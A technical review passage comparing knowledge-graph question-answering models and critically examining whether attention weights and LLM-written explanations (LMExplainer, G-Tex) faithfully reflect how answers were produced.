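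Only the extra token and the extra node are mixed directly, so the rest of the text and the graph get the new information only in later layers. For *sea* to influence how the model represents the word "crab", its message must pass to the node *crab*, then to the extra node and across to the extra token, and finally to the word. This takes three layers. The connection between the text and the graph is still narrow, but the model uses it repeatedly.

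GreaseLM also removes the text-only embedding from the answer score. The score depends on the final vectors of the extra token and the extra node, plus a pooled vector of the concepts, all of which are computed from both the text and the graph. The graph may still matter little, because the mixing network could learn to pass the text's part through and discard most of the rest. This would be harder to notice because researchers can no longer remove a separate text input to see how the model does without it.

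### How much accuracy the graph added

These results from 2019 to 2022 are on the in-house CommonsenseQA test, and all use RoBERTa-large as the language model. The spread is the variation between training runs.

| System | How the text reaches the answer score | Accuracy | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa alone | Directly | 68.7% | 0.6 |
| KagNet | As part of the graph vector | 69.0% | 0.8 |
| MHGRN | Directly | 71.1% | 0.8 |
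| QA-GNN | Directly and through the context node | 73.4% | 0.9 |
| GreaseLM | After mixing with the graph | 74.2% | 0.4 |

MHGRN and QA-GNN each improved on the system before it by more than two points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between QA-GNN and GreaseLM is about ten questions out of 1,241. When Chen and colleagues reran both systems, they got 72.4% for QA-GNN and 72.6% for GreaseLM, so it isn't clear that repeated mixing helps on this test.

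Adding a graph usually helped less when the language model was better. KagNet added 2.9 points to the smaller version of BERT (RoBERTa's predecessor), 1.3 to the larger version, and 0.3 to RoBERTa. MHGRN added 5.2 points to the larger BERT and 2.4 to RoBERTa. This fits with the later result that Llama-2-7B does better without a graph than any system in the table.

A graph encoder can also make a system worse. RoBERTa scored 68.4% on this test with RGCN, an earlier encoder that has a separate transformation for each relation and no attention weights. This was slightly below RoBERTa alone. On OpenBookQA, researchers often used AristoRoBERTa, a version of RoBERTa that receives relevant science facts as extra text. It scored 78.4% alone, 74.6% with RGCN, 82.8% with QA-GNN and 84.8% with GreaseLM.

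With plain RoBERTa, QA-GNN raised OpenBookQA accuracy from 64.8% to 67.8%, but the spread between runs was more than two points for both. In the notes to their released code, Yasunaga and colleagues warn that training on this dataset is unstable and that the best result changes with the random seed and the version of the software libraries. They suggest starting from one of their successful models. On MedQA-USMLE, a set of four-option medical exam questions, the gains were small. The language model alone scored 37.2%, compared with 38.0% for QA-GNN and 38.5% for GreaseLM.

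### What the links to the context node contribute

Yasunaga and colleagues tested the context node by removing its edges to the concepts. Accuracy on the development questions fell from 76.5% to 74.8%, compared with 73.1% for RoBERTa alone. So about half of QA-GNN's gain on these questions depended on messages passing between the text and the graph, while the other half remained when only the final network combined them. Linking the context node to every concept, not just those in the text, gave 76.4%, so the exact choice of links seems to matter very little.

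They argue that these links help most with questions that contain negation, which the matching step ignores. On the in-house test questions with words such as "not" or "unlikely", the results were:

- RoBERTa alone: 54.2%
- KagNet: 54.2%
- MHGRN: 54.8%
- QA-GNN without links to the context node: 55.1%
- QA-GNN: 58.8%

The pattern is what you would expect if message passing lets the text change how the model uses the concepts. But the sample is small. *GreaseLM* reports 83 questions with negation in the development set, and if the test set has about as many, QA-GNN's lead over RoBERTa there is about four questions. On the development set, the reported accuracies work out to 53 correct answers for RoBERTa, 55 for QA-GNN and 58 for GreaseLM. These differences all point the same way, but each is small enough to be luck.

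Yasunaga and colleagues also reworded individual questions to see whether the models' answers changed. One question asks what you may become if you have to read a very dry book, and the options are "bored" and "interested". RoBERTa answered "bored" to every version. QA-GNN answered "bored" to the original and correctly switched to "interested" when a single "not" was added before either "dry" or "become". With a "not" in both places, the right answer is "bored" again, but QA-GNN still answered "interested". It may have learned to switch whenever the question contains a "not", without understanding negation. Switching this way would still be right more often than ignoring the word.

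A less noticed result from the same experiments bears more directly on explanations. When Yasunaga and colleagues removed the relation types from the messages and the attention weights, accuracy on the development questions fell only from 76.5% to 75.6%. Without relation types, the encoder can't distinguish a fact about where crabs live from one about what crabs are, or even from one stating that two concepts are opposites. It still kept about 2.5 of the 3.5 points that the full system gained over RoBERTa. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from which concepts are connected rather than how they are related. Other researchers later matched these systems' accuracy with a much simpler encoder that does little more than count edges.

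## Reading an explanation off the attention weights

QA-GNN calculates an attention weight for every edge in each of its five layers, separately for each answer option. There are too many weights to read, so researchers use a procedure to choose a few nodes and edges to show. Different procedures can produce quite different explanations from the same weights.

### Searching outward from the context node

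Yasunaga and colleagues use best-first search. The program lists the edges that leave the context node and follows the one with the highest weight. It then adds the edges that leave the concept it has reached, follows the highest-weighted edge on the list, and repeats. Edges it passed over stay on the list, so it can go back to them.

One of their examples is a question involving an elevator and a basement. They searched from the context node to the question's concepts, and from there to the option's concepts or to concepts that the text doesn't mention. The high weights ran from the context node to *elevator* and *basement*, from both of these to *building*, and from *building* to *office building*, which was the model's answer. The search shows that the two clues meet at *building*, while a single path would have shown only one of them.

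In the crab example, the search through *crab* and *salt water* found *sea* and *ocean*, but retrieval had already largely narrowed the candidates to concepts that connect the two. If *crab* and *salt water* were the only concepts matched in the text, every other concept in a two-hop subgraph would be a neighbour of both. The search would then find a connecting concept whatever the weights were, and the weights would only determine which one.

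The search also leaves out the context node's direct edge to *office building*. This edge exists because the concept is in the answer option, but the search never shows it because it must go through the question's concepts first.

The direction of the edges is also easy to misread. In Yasunaga and colleagues' formula, the weight between the context node and *elevator* scales the message that the context node sends to *elevator*. Their wording, that the context node "attends to" *elevator*, suggests the reverse. Messages from the concepts back to the context node have separate weights, which the outward search does not use, even though these messages affect the context node's final vector, one of the inputs to the answer score.

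### Reading off whole paths

KagNet weights paths instead of single edges, so its explanations need no search. Lin and colleagues take the pairs of question and option concepts with the highest weights, then show the one or two highest-weighted paths for each pair. They report that these paths were highly related to the inference, and that *fountain*, an irrelevant concept in their example, received little weight.

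A path is easy to read because it includes the relations and has a clear start and end. KagNet's weights also improve its accuracy slightly. Removing the path weights lowered accuracy on the in-house CommonsenseQA test from 57.2% to 56.1%, and removing the pair weights had about the same effect.

Reading KagNet's pair weights first and then its path weights can be misleading, because KagNet multiplies each path's vector by both. Suppose one pair has a weight of 0.5 and ten paths with a weight of 0.1 each, while another pair has a weight of 0.3 and a single path, whose weight must be 1. Each path in the first pair then counts for 0.05, and the single path in the second counts for 0.30. If you look only at the top pair, you will show a path with a sixth of the weight of the one you left out.

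KagNet also calculates the pair weight from the text and the two concepts' vectors, without using the paths between them. A pair can therefore get the highest weight even if all its paths are nonsense, and the explanation will still show one of those paths as the best. Pruning doesn't always prevent this, because Lin and colleagues didn't prune pairs with fewer than three paths.

MHGRN's path decoder first picks the option concept with the highest weight, then the path length with the highest weight, and finally the highest-scoring path of that length that ends at that concept. The last stage is fast because the program can extend the best partial paths one edge at a time instead of listing every complete path.

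Each stage considers only the option with the highest weight from the previous stage. If one-hop paths have a weight of 0.51 and two-hop paths 0.49, the decoder will never show a two-hop path.

Ties are another problem. As the previous section explained, the score doesn't depend on which concept is in the middle of a path. It depends on the type of the question concept where the path starts, but not on which concept it is. If paths from *crab* and from some other question concept of the same type reach *salt water* through the same relations, they tie, and the decoder chooses between them arbitrarily.

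*Scalable Multi-Hop Relational Reasoning for Knowledge-Aware Question Answering* presents two decoded paths, both for questions that MHGRN answered correctly. One path links concepts from the question to the answer in a chain. The other reaches the answer through concepts that the question doesn't mention, and it fits the relation on which the question was built, between *chapel* and the answer. This path is sensible, but some of the wrong options probably have one just like it.

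### Ranking concepts

LMExplainer produces a list of concepts, which is the easiest kind of explanation to read and to turn into sentences. Chen and colleagues rank the nodes by the attention weights in the last layer and keep the top few, which they call reason-elements.

LMExplainer doesn't specify how it turns edge weights into node scores, and the obvious methods give different results. The weights on the edges entering a node add up to one, so if you score each node by its total incoming weight, every node scores 1 and the nodes can't be ranked. Totalling the outgoing weights gives a ranking, but it favours nodes with many neighbours. If every edge had a weight of one-third, a node that sends messages to 20 others would score 6.7, while one that sends messages to two would score 0.67.

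A list also doesn't show how the concepts are connected. LMExplainer correctly answered *reading* when asked what someone is doing if they are sitting quietly and their eyes are moving. Its top five concepts were *quiet chattering mind*, *not making sound*, *mind focuses*, *glasses for people with poor eyesight* and *war*. Glasses are obviously connected to reading, but a reader can't tell from the list why *war* is included.

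### The round brush question

The most informative of QA-GNN's published cases compares three versions of one question. The original asks what a round brush is an example of if it is not used for hair. Yasunaga and colleagues then removed the "not", and separately replaced "hair" with "art". They looked at the weights from the context node to the question's concepts:

| Version | Weights in the final layer | RoBERTa's answer | QA-GNN's answer | Correct answer |
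|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not used for hair | High on *round brush*, low on *hair* | Hair brush | Art supply | Art supply |
| Used for hair | High on *hair* | Hair brush | Hair brush | Hair brush |
| Not used for art | Low on *art* | Hair brush | Hair brush | Hair brush |

In the first layer, the weights for the original question were spread over the question's concepts. The difference between *round brush* and *hair* appeared only after several rounds of message passing. Yasunaga and colleagues conclude that QA-GNN adapts its attention to the structure of the question.

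This is better evidence than a single picture, because the weights changed in a consistent way when the question changed. It shows that QA-GNN's weights can respond to a "not".

It doesn't establish that the change in weights produced the change in answer. Removing "not" also changes the text embedding, which goes directly to the final network as well as into the attention calculation. The weights and the answer could both have changed for that reason, even if neither affected the other. (Whether attention weights track influence on the answer is the subject of a later section.)

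The interpretation is also a bit too flexible. A low weight on *hair* seems right because the question excludes hair, but a high weight would have seemed right too, since you need to know about hair to rule out *hair brush*. The low weight therefore isn't strong support for the interpretation. The high weight on *round brush* and the low weight on *hair* also aren't independent observations, because the weights leaving the context node add up to one, and a higher weight on *round brush* leaves less for everything else.

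Yasunaga and colleagues don't state how they chose their examples or how many others they looked at. CommonsenseQA has 1,221 development questions, so even if only one picture in 20 made sense, there would be about 61 good ones to choose from. A few examples can show that sensible pictures exist, but not how common they are. A random sample that included wrong answers would be much more useful. Chen and colleagues at least publish a wrong answer, in the *clean room* case.

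### How the number of neighbours changes the picture

A node's number of connections affects the weights on its edges. Under QA-GNN's published formula, if every edge in the graph has the same score, a node with one neighbour and a link to itself gives each of its two edges a weight of 0.5, while a node with 49 neighbours and a link to itself gives each of its 50 edges a weight of 0.02.

In a drawing of the graph, the first node has a thick line and the second is surrounded by thin ones. With a cut-off of 0.1, all of the second node's edges disappear, and a user will conclude that the model ignored that node. Best-first search can also wrongly pass over these edges, because it compares edges from different nodes and follows the one with the highest raw weight.

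The trap can also hide a real preference. Suppose one edge from the well-connected node has a weight of 0.10, while its other 49 edges share the remaining 0.90. That edge has about five times the weight of each of the others, but it would still look thin next to an edge with a weight of 0.5. One way to correct for this is to multiply each weight by the number of edges leaving the node, so that an equal share always comes out as 1:

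| Edge | Edges leaving the node | Raw weight | Raw weight × number of edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the node with one neighbour | 2 | 0.50 | 1 |
| From the node with 49 neighbours, all scores equal | 50 | 0.02 | 1 |
| From the node with 49 neighbours, highest-scoring edge | 50 | 0.10 | 5 |

The corrected number measures how strongly the model weighted an edge relative to the other edges at the same node. The model still multiplies the message by the raw weight, so it makes sense to report both.

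The round brush comparison mostly avoids this problem. The matcher skips "not", so the context node has about the same number of edges whether or not the question contains the word. Comparisons between unrelated questions are less reliable, because a question that mentions more concepts will have thinner lines from the context node.

Two other errors come from the drawing itself. Messages can pass both ways between two concepts, with a separate weight for each direction. If the two nodes in the example were neighbours, the weight would be 0.5 in one direction and 0.02 in the other, so a line without an arrow could show only one of them. Pictures also tend to leave out a node's link to itself. If that link has a weight of 0.9 and the node's only neighbour gets 0.1, a program that scales the lines to the thickest one visible could draw a bold line for the neighbour's message despite its low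 weight.

### Choices to make and report

The choice of layer affects the explanation. For the round brush question, a picture of the first layer's attention would have shown no clear preference. Yasunaga and colleagues say which layer they used for that question but not for the elevator and crab questions. Chen and colleagues use the last layer.

A message travels only one edge per layer, so a chain of edges from a single layer is also not a route that information took. Information needs three layers to get from the context node to *office building* through *elevator* and *building*, and each step is scaled by a different layer's weight. Suppose these weights are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 in the first three layers, which gives a product of 0.02. If all three edges have a weight of 0.6 in the last layer, multiplying that layer's weights gives 0.216, more than ten times as high.

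Many attention networks calculate several sets of weights in parallel, called heads. *Source code for torch_geometric.nn.conv.gat_conv*, from the graph neural network library PyTorch Geometric, describes an attention layer that can return one weight per edge for each head. The user has to decide how to combine these weights, and the choice can change which edge ranks first. Suppose a node has three edges, A, B and C, with weights of 0.7, 0.3 and 0 in one head and 0, 0.5 and 0.5 in the other. Averaging the heads puts B first with 0.40, ahead of A with 0.35, but taking the maximum puts A first with 0.7.

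Showing only the top three edges produces a tidy picture even when the weights are nearly equal. For the node with 50 equally weighted edges, the picture would include only 6% of the node's weight, and the choice of edges would be arbitrary. Stating the percentage of the weight shown would make this obvious.

**Answer option.** Users normally see only the subgraph for the option the model chose, although a rejected option may have an equally convincing one, as in the glue stick example. In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked people to rate MHGRN's top path for every option. An interface could similarly show the runner-up's subgraph beside the chosen option's, using the same layer, heads and cut-off. Users should compare the facts in the two subgraphs, not line thickness, because the model normalizes the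 weights separately in each option's graph.

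## Turning highlighted concepts into a written explanation

A list of concepts like *quiet chattering mind*, *glasses for people with poor eyesight* and *war* doesn't explain why a system answered *reading*. LMExplainer therefore passes the list to a second language model, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which turns it into a paragraph that is much easier to read. But a good language model can connect almost any concept to almost any answer, whether or not the concept affected the first system's choice.

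### From ranked concepts to prose

After pruning the subgraph, choosing an answer and ranking the concepts by attention, LMExplainer uses the top few reason-elements (five in the published examples) in two more steps:

1. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 writes a "why-choose" text about the chosen answer, then a "why-not-choose" text about the other options.
2. GPT-4 scores the explanation from 1 to 5 for faithfulness, completeness, minimality (leaving out anything unnecessary) and accuracy. Chen and colleagues call this step the LM Debugger.

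The prompt for the why-choose text contains the question, the options, the chosen answer, the ranked concepts and a request for "concise explanations for why each reason-element supports" the answer. It doesn't include the edges between the concepts or the weights themselves, so GPT-4 has to guess how each concept is relevant.

The wording of the prompt also rules out some true explanations. An attention weight is always positive, even when the message it multiplies makes an answer less likely. If the joint model treated a concept as evidence against its answer, the question in the prompt would still be how that concept supports the answer.

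GPT-4 has even less information for the why-not-choose text, which it writes from the first text and the list of remaining options. The joint model scores every option, but the prompt includes neither those scores nor any concepts that counted for or against the rejected options.

*XplainLLM* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used this method to build a dataset of 24,204 explanations for two models, RoBERTa-large and Llama-3-8B, which the researchers fine-tuned on CommonsenseQA. Each entry has 50 concepts ranked by attention, a why-choose text of about 95 words, a why-not-choose text of about 86 words, and scores from GPT-4. The survey *LLMs for Explainable AI* (2025) lists the dataset as one of eight benchmarks for explainable AI.

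Human reviewers checked every explanation in XplainLLM and sent inaccurate ones back to GPT for rewriting. They could tell whether an explanation was clear and made sense, but they couldn't see what had produced the model's answer, so the rewrites probably made the explanations more plausible without making them more faithful.

### A reason for every concept

The *clean room* case shows what can go wrong. When LMExplainer gave this wrong answer to the question of what parents tell a child to do on the weekend, its top concepts were *Place Baseball*, *Asleep*, *Subway*, *Ups* and *Mentors*. The generator found a reason for each. The right-hand column of this table has invented reasons for one of the options that LMExplainer rejected:

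| Concept | Generated reason for *clean room* | Invented reason for *go out to play* |
|---|---|---|
| *Place Baseball* | Some activities require cleaning up | Children play baseball outside |
| *Asleep* | Cleaning could come before rest | Children sleep well after playing |
| *Subway* | It could symbolize daily routines | A family could take it to the park |
| *Ups* | It might relate to picking things up | It suggests getting up and going out |
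| *Mentors* | Parents teach responsibility | Parents encourage children to be active |

The invented reasons are no worse, and *Place Baseball* fits *go out to play* much better. So being able to write a sensible paragraph from these concepts is almost no evidence that they led to *clean room*.

The generator concluded that the concepts "hint at themes of responsibility, routine, and organization", then used these themes to reject the other options. For example, it rejected *study* because studying is a mental task and doesn't involve physical organization. But these themes weren't in the joint model's output; the generator had made them up a few sentences earlier.

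This also happens when the answer is right. In the *reading* case, LMExplainer's answer was right and *war* was still among its top five concepts. Other correct answers have equally odd lists. For a question about what might happen if you set a cup down carelessly, the answer was *spillage* and the concepts were *cold day*, *careless*, *past can*, *quite possible* and *written document*. The explanation was that the person is careless and has quite possibly spilled things in the past. The generator had turned *past can* into a history of spills and left out *cold day* and *written document*.

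In XplainLLM's sample entry, the model was asked how Lucy sees John, who cares for her but can't express affection, and it correctly answered *unfeeling*. The top concepts were *enraged*, *delay*, *abiogenesis* (the origin of life from nonliving matter), *sneerer* and *helpable*. According to the explanation, these "seem unrelated at first". It then connects three of them to the answer, but gives no separate reason for *delay* or *abiogenesis*.

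In all these cases, the list of concepts is more useful than the paragraph for checking the system. A user who sees *subway* or *abiogenesis* near the top of the list has reason to be suspicious, but fluent prose tends to remove that reason. An interface that shows the paragraph should at least show the list beside it.

### The case for written explanations

Chen and colleagues accept that attention to single words is not an explanation. They argue that concepts from a knowledge graph are closer to the units people reason with, and that a fixed list of them makes the generator less likely to invent things. They also compare LMExplainer with PathReasoner, an earlier system that explains the answer *reading* with four separate chains of facts. Users have to work out which chain matters. LMExplainer gives them a single account that also covers the rejected options, which is probably what most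 users want.

To test whether the generator adds anything to the explanation, Chen and colleagues gave the *reading* case to Llama-2-70B, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4 then rated how similar each pair of explanations was in meaning on a scale from 0 to 1, giving scores of 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85. From these scores, they concluded that the generators mainly act as "translators" of the joint model's reasoning.

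The result doesn't support this conclusion very well. All three generators received the same question and answer, so their explanations would probably have been similar without any list of concepts. The points GPT-4 listed as shared were sitting quietly, moving eyes and using glasses. The first two are in the question, and only the glasses had to come from the list. A more informative test would give the generators a list from a different question. If the new explanation of *reading* were just as convincing, the list would be contributing little to it.

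The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) finds that explanations written by large language models are more plausible than other kinds but are not guaranteed to be faithful. They are also very sensitive to the prompt and the choice of generator.

### What the ratings measure

Chen and colleagues randomly selected 20 question-answer pairs and asked three experts in language processing, 50 crowd workers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the explanations. The raters answered "disagree", "neutral" or "agree" to seven statements, such as "I trust this explanation of how the AI model works". After conversion to a scale from 0 to 1, the average scores were:

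| Raters | Lowest of the seven scores | Highest of the seven scores |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Crowd workers | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

These good scores show that people found the explanations clear and convincing. One expert said the reasoning was understandable even when the model's prediction was wrong. But none of the raters could see what had produced the answer, so the scores measure plausibility. This applies even to the accuracy rating, which Chen and colleagues define as whether explanations "align with users' knowledge or expectations", so a faithful explanation of a strange computation would score badly.

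*XplainLLM* includes the same table of ratings, so its human evaluation isn't independent support for LMExplainer's. But it also separates the crowd workers' ratings by whether the model's prediction was right. The workers scored accuracy at 0.87 for correct predictions and 0.64 for incorrect ones, and understandability at 0.91 and 0.74. An explanation can faithfully describe how a model reached a wrong answer, so if the workers had been able to judge faithfulness, there would be no obvious reason for accuracy to fall this much. The simplest explanation is that people like an argument less when they disagree with its conclusion.

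The wording of the scale caused another problem. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between trust and understandability, and took this to mean that clearer explanations increase trust. But for both statements, their instructions define "disagree" as meaning that the explanation is unclear or too complex. A worker who found a text confusing was therefore told to give it the lowest score for trust as well, which could account for some of the correlation.

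The GPT ratings add little. For the *spillage* explanation, both models gave the highest rating on all seven statements but commented that several concepts seemed irrelevant. GPT-3.5 wrote that it had therefore rated completeness as neutral, but its actual rating was "agree".

### GPT-4's faithfulness scores

The LM Debugger is supposed to measure faithfulness directly. GPT-4 receives the question, the options, the model's answer, the concepts and the explanation, along with an instruction to act as an expert on the model's inner workings. But it receives no data about them, such as the node vectors or the results of changing the graph.

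The LMExplainer prompt also ties the scale to the model's accuracy, defining a score of 1 as equivalent to 0% accuracy and a score of 5 as equivalent to 100%. GPT-4 can usually answer a commonsense question itself, so it can simply give a low score whenever its own answer differs from the one given.

This probably explains the most impressive result that Chen and colleagues report. With a threshold of 3, the faithfulness and accuracy scores separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly. The joint model is right about 78% of the time, so a random sample of 20 questions would include only four or five wrong answers. You would also expect this result from a test of correctness rather than faithfulness. In the blanket example from the beginning, if a model picks an option because it has two words, the explanation "it has two words" should get a 5 for faithfulness whether the option is right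 or wrong.

Individual scores support the same conclusion. The explanation of *clean room* got 1 for faithfulness, while the explanation of *unfeeling*, whose top concepts included *abiogenesis*, got 4. The comparison isn't exact because the prompts differed somewhat (XplainLLM's prompt leaves out the link to model accuracy and advises against being too strict). But GPT-4's written criticism of the *clean room* text was that it was "attributing abstract thought where only statistical patterns apply", which the *unfeeling* text also does.

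A score that detects wrong answers could still be useful, but asking GPT-4 the question and comparing its answer with the model's would be a simpler way to detect them, without the graph or the explanation.

### Which model is being explained

Chen and colleagues present LMExplainer as a way to explain the reasoning of an existing language model, such as RoBERTa-large, but the attention weights come from a joint model that has a graph encoder and is trained differently. The joint model scored 77.31% on the in-house CommonsenseQA test, compared with 70.19% for RoBERTa-large alone. So for at least 88 of the 1,241 questions, LMExplainer explains an answer that RoBERTa-large didn't give.

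The paper's description of the 20-question evaluation wrongly gives RoBERTa-large's accuracy as 77.97%, which is the joint model's score on the development questions. RoBERTa-large alone scored 74.28% on those questions.

Chen and colleagues call the graph a "surrogate" for the language model. In research on explanations, a surrogate is normally a simpler model trained to copy another model's answers, including its mistakes. Chen and colleagues instead trained the joint model to give correct answers. This training pushes the joint model away from RoBERTa-large's answer whenever that answer is wrong, so the joint model is least useful as a guide to RoBERTa-large's mistakes, where an explanation would be most valuable.

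None of this matters to a developer who uses the joint model itself to answer questions, but the graph then has to be worth adding. With Llama-2-7B, adding it slightly lowered accuracy on the CommonsenseQA test and raised accuracy on OpenBookQA only from 78.4% to 79.4%. Someone who already has the fine-tuned Llama model would be replacing it with one that is about equally accurate, and the explanations would apply to the new model, not the original.

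Chen and colleagues extend their work to models whose internals are private, such as GPT-4. Their program finds XplainLLM entries similar to a new question and puts them in GPT-4's prompt as examples to imitate. On 20 questions chosen to provoke made-up claims, this raised the debugger's faithfulness score for GPT-4-turbo from 3.67 to 4.05, but lowered it for Llama-3-8B from 3.50 to 3.35. The examples come from the attention weights of other models, so they can show GPT-4 what an explanation should look like but contain no information about how GPT-4 reaches its answers.

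### Building the highlights into the writer

LMExplainer uses one model to answer the question and another to write the explanation. *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) presents G-Tex, a system meant to connect these two steps more closely. G-Tex uses a graph of words from the input text rather than a knowledge graph, and its edges join words that received a lot of attention.

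Yuan and colleagues first trained a language model, T5 or BART, only to give answers, and used its attention weights to pick out important words or pairs of words. They joined these into a graph and added a graph neural network layer three-quarters of the way through the part of the model that reads the input. They then trained this larger model to produce the answer and a written explanation together. The highlights therefore affect the calculation that produces the text, but they show the attention of the first model rather than the one that gives the final answer.

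Unlike Chen and colleagues, they measured faithfulness by changing the input. They made 16 altered versions of each input by inserting random adjectives before nouns. If an adjective changes the model's answer, a faithful explanation of the new answer should mention it, so an explanation that leaves it out fails the test.

They report the failures in two ways: as a share of the inputs whose answer changed, and as a share of all inputs. Dividing the second figure by the first gives roughly how often the answer changed. These are the results for T5 on e-SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and ComVE, where it is to spot which of two statements defies common sense:

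| Dataset and model | Inputs whose answer changed | Failures among those inputs | Failures among all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, plain T5 | 37% | 47.7% | 17.7% |
| e-SNLI, G-Tex with linked phrases | 30% | 33.3% | 10.1% |
| ComVE, plain T5 | 75% | 92.4% | 69.0% |
| ComVE, G-Tex with single words | 63% | 90.5% | 57.5% |

On e-SNLI, the explanations improved: when an inserted word changed the answer, G-Tex was noticeably more likely to mention that word. The drop on ComVE, from 69.0% to 57.5%, looks larger, but it came almost entirely from the model changing its answer less often, which is good but does not make the explanations more faithful. When the answer did change, the explanation was still unfaithful about nine times in ten.

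Yuan and colleagues also tried adding a sentence to the input that listed the most important words, which is close to what LMExplainer's prompt does. With T5 and single words, this reduced the failure rate on e-SNLI from 17.7% to 14.7% but left it at 68.9% on ComVE. The graph layer worked better. So giving a generator the right words doesn't guarantee that it will use them.

An explanation can pass the test by repeating the inserted word without saying what that word did. Yuan and colleagues also built G-Tex for models like T5 that have separate parts for reading and writing, which most current language models don't have. On ECQA, a version of CommonsenseQA with human-written explanations, BART's accuracy was 56.9% without G-Tex. With G-Tex, it ranged from 41.8% to 58.0%, and only two of the nine versions did better than the plain model.

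### Do written explanations follow the evidence?

Recent research has looked at this more carefully, mostly for systems that use tabular data instead of knowledge graphs. Many of these studies use SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input raised or lowered a prediction. SHAP values are signed, so researchers can check whether a written explanation gets the direction of each input's effect right.

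*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) tested five language models on explaining decisions, such as a refused loan, from the three largest SHAP values. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated the direction of a feature's effect correctly 98.6% of the time, GPT-4.1 94.4%, and GPT-4o-mini only 71.2%. In 86% of the errors, the model presented a feature that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the unfavourable decision.

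Some of these errors came from the language model's prior assumptions. In a dataset of Saudi employees, having one to five years of experience always counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o-mini's explanations stated the opposite in 37 of 39 cases, because the model associated more experience with more commitment. In other cases the evidence contained no reason for the decision, so the model made one up. Two models, for example, generated text telling students who had never failed a class that their record showed past "challenges". This closely resembles the *clean room* case, except that here the researchers had evidence to compare the text with.

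*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) gives a single example of an even worse error. A generated text attributed a borrower's high risk partly to age, income and the purpose of the loan, although the evidence in the prompt showed that all three had lowered the risk.

In *NEURON* (2026), written explanations of medical predictions scored 0.807 on human-oriented criteria, compared with 0.558 for raw SHAP values. The factors mentioned in the texts accounted for 94% of the total SHAP attribution. Together with Claude's 98.6%, this suggests that a good model can report clear evidence quite accurately. However, coverage only measures whether a text mentions a factor, not whether it describes the factor correctly.

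Even an accurate text may not help anyone predict what a system will do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, showed GPT-5-mini a model's answer to one question about a passage and asked it to predict the model's answer to another. They measured how much an explanation of the first answer improved these predictions, for three different models:

| Explanation | Gain in correct predictions (percentage points) |
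|---|---|
| The most influential words, in a fixed template | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| The influential evidence, rewritten fluently by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The model's own reason, written after its answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The most influential sentence, in a fixed template | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| The model's step-by-step reasoning before its answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |

LMExplainer's lists of isolated concepts are most like the first row, and its paragraphs are most like the second. The template that quoted a whole sentence was far more useful than the fluent rewriting, probably because it kept more of the original information. Llama's step-by-step reasoning improved GPT-5-mini's predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points, but it also improved predictions of other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. Most of the gain therefore came from help with the passage rather than information about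 Llama.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used a control that would suit LMExplainer well. Language models judged how far off a forecast of a household's electricity use was, with an explanation of that forecast, an explanation of a different forecast, or no explanation. Their accuracy was 47.9%, 45.8% and 45.0% respectively, and these differences are small enough to be chance. Their average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.95, 3.90 and 3.81, in the same order, so having some explanation seemed to matter more than its content.

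In another experiment, they altered the inputs to make the forecasts unreliable. The judges, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, noticed 30% of the bad forecasts when they saw no explanation, but only 15% when they saw one. These explanations were written to describe the SHAP values for the altered inputs, so an explanation can follow its evidence and still mislead. Human judges might react differently.

One possible fix is to check each text before anyone sees it. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system in which a language model extracts the claims from an explanation, including each input's rank, value and direction. The system compares these claims with the SHAP table and sends any errors back for revision. LMExplainer could use a similar check to confirm that a text mentions all five concepts in the right order, but it couldn't check direction because attention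 weights don't have one. Another approach is to test the highlighted part of the graph itself. *From Nodes to Narratives* (2025) does this by removing that part and measuring how much the model's accuracy falls.

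## Why a high attention weight need not mean influence on the answer

Pictures, ranked lists and written explanations all depend on the assumption that the facts with the highest attention weights did the most to produce the answer. That assumption can be wrong even when the graph as a whole influenced the answer. A high weight can multiply a tiny message, and later layers can weaken what an earlier layer passed on. Very different weights can also lead to the same answer, and a small change to the graph can rearrange the weights without changing the answer.

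### The weight is only part of the contribution

A node receives each neighbour's message multiplied by an attention weight. Suppose *crab* sends *sea* a message of size 0.1 with a weight of 0.8, and *salt water* sends *sea* a message of size 2.0 with a weight of 0.2. (The size of a message is the length of its vector.) The sizes of their contributions are:

$$0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.08, \qquad 0.2 \times 2.0 = 0.40$$

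In a picture where line thickness shows attention weight, the line from *crab* would be four times as thick as the line from *salt water*, although *salt water* contributes five times as much.

The softmax makes cases like this more likely. The weights have to add up to one, so some edge gets a high weight even if none of the neighbours' messages are useful. That high weight does the least harm if the edge's message is small.

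*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), a paper on transformers, proposes measuring the size of each vector after multiplying it by its attention weight. A graph encoder could do this easily because it already computes both the weights and the vectors. The picture would then show these sizes, 0.08 and 0.40.

A message's size doesn't determine its influence on the answer. If two neighbours contribute (0.4, 0) and (−0.4, 0), their messages cancel out, and a message of (0, 0.4) has no effect if the later layers use only the first number. The size also doesn't show whether a message made the answer more or less likely.

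### Weights multiply from one layer to the next

Suppose information can travel from *crab* to *salt water* by two paths of two edges each:

| Path | Weights | Average | Product | Smaller weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through *sea* | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.2 |
| Through *beach* | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The path through *sea* has the higher average weight, but the path through *beach* passes on more information. The second layer multiplies the first layer's output by its own weight, so a weight of 0.9 followed by one of 0.2 gives a combined weight of only 0.18.

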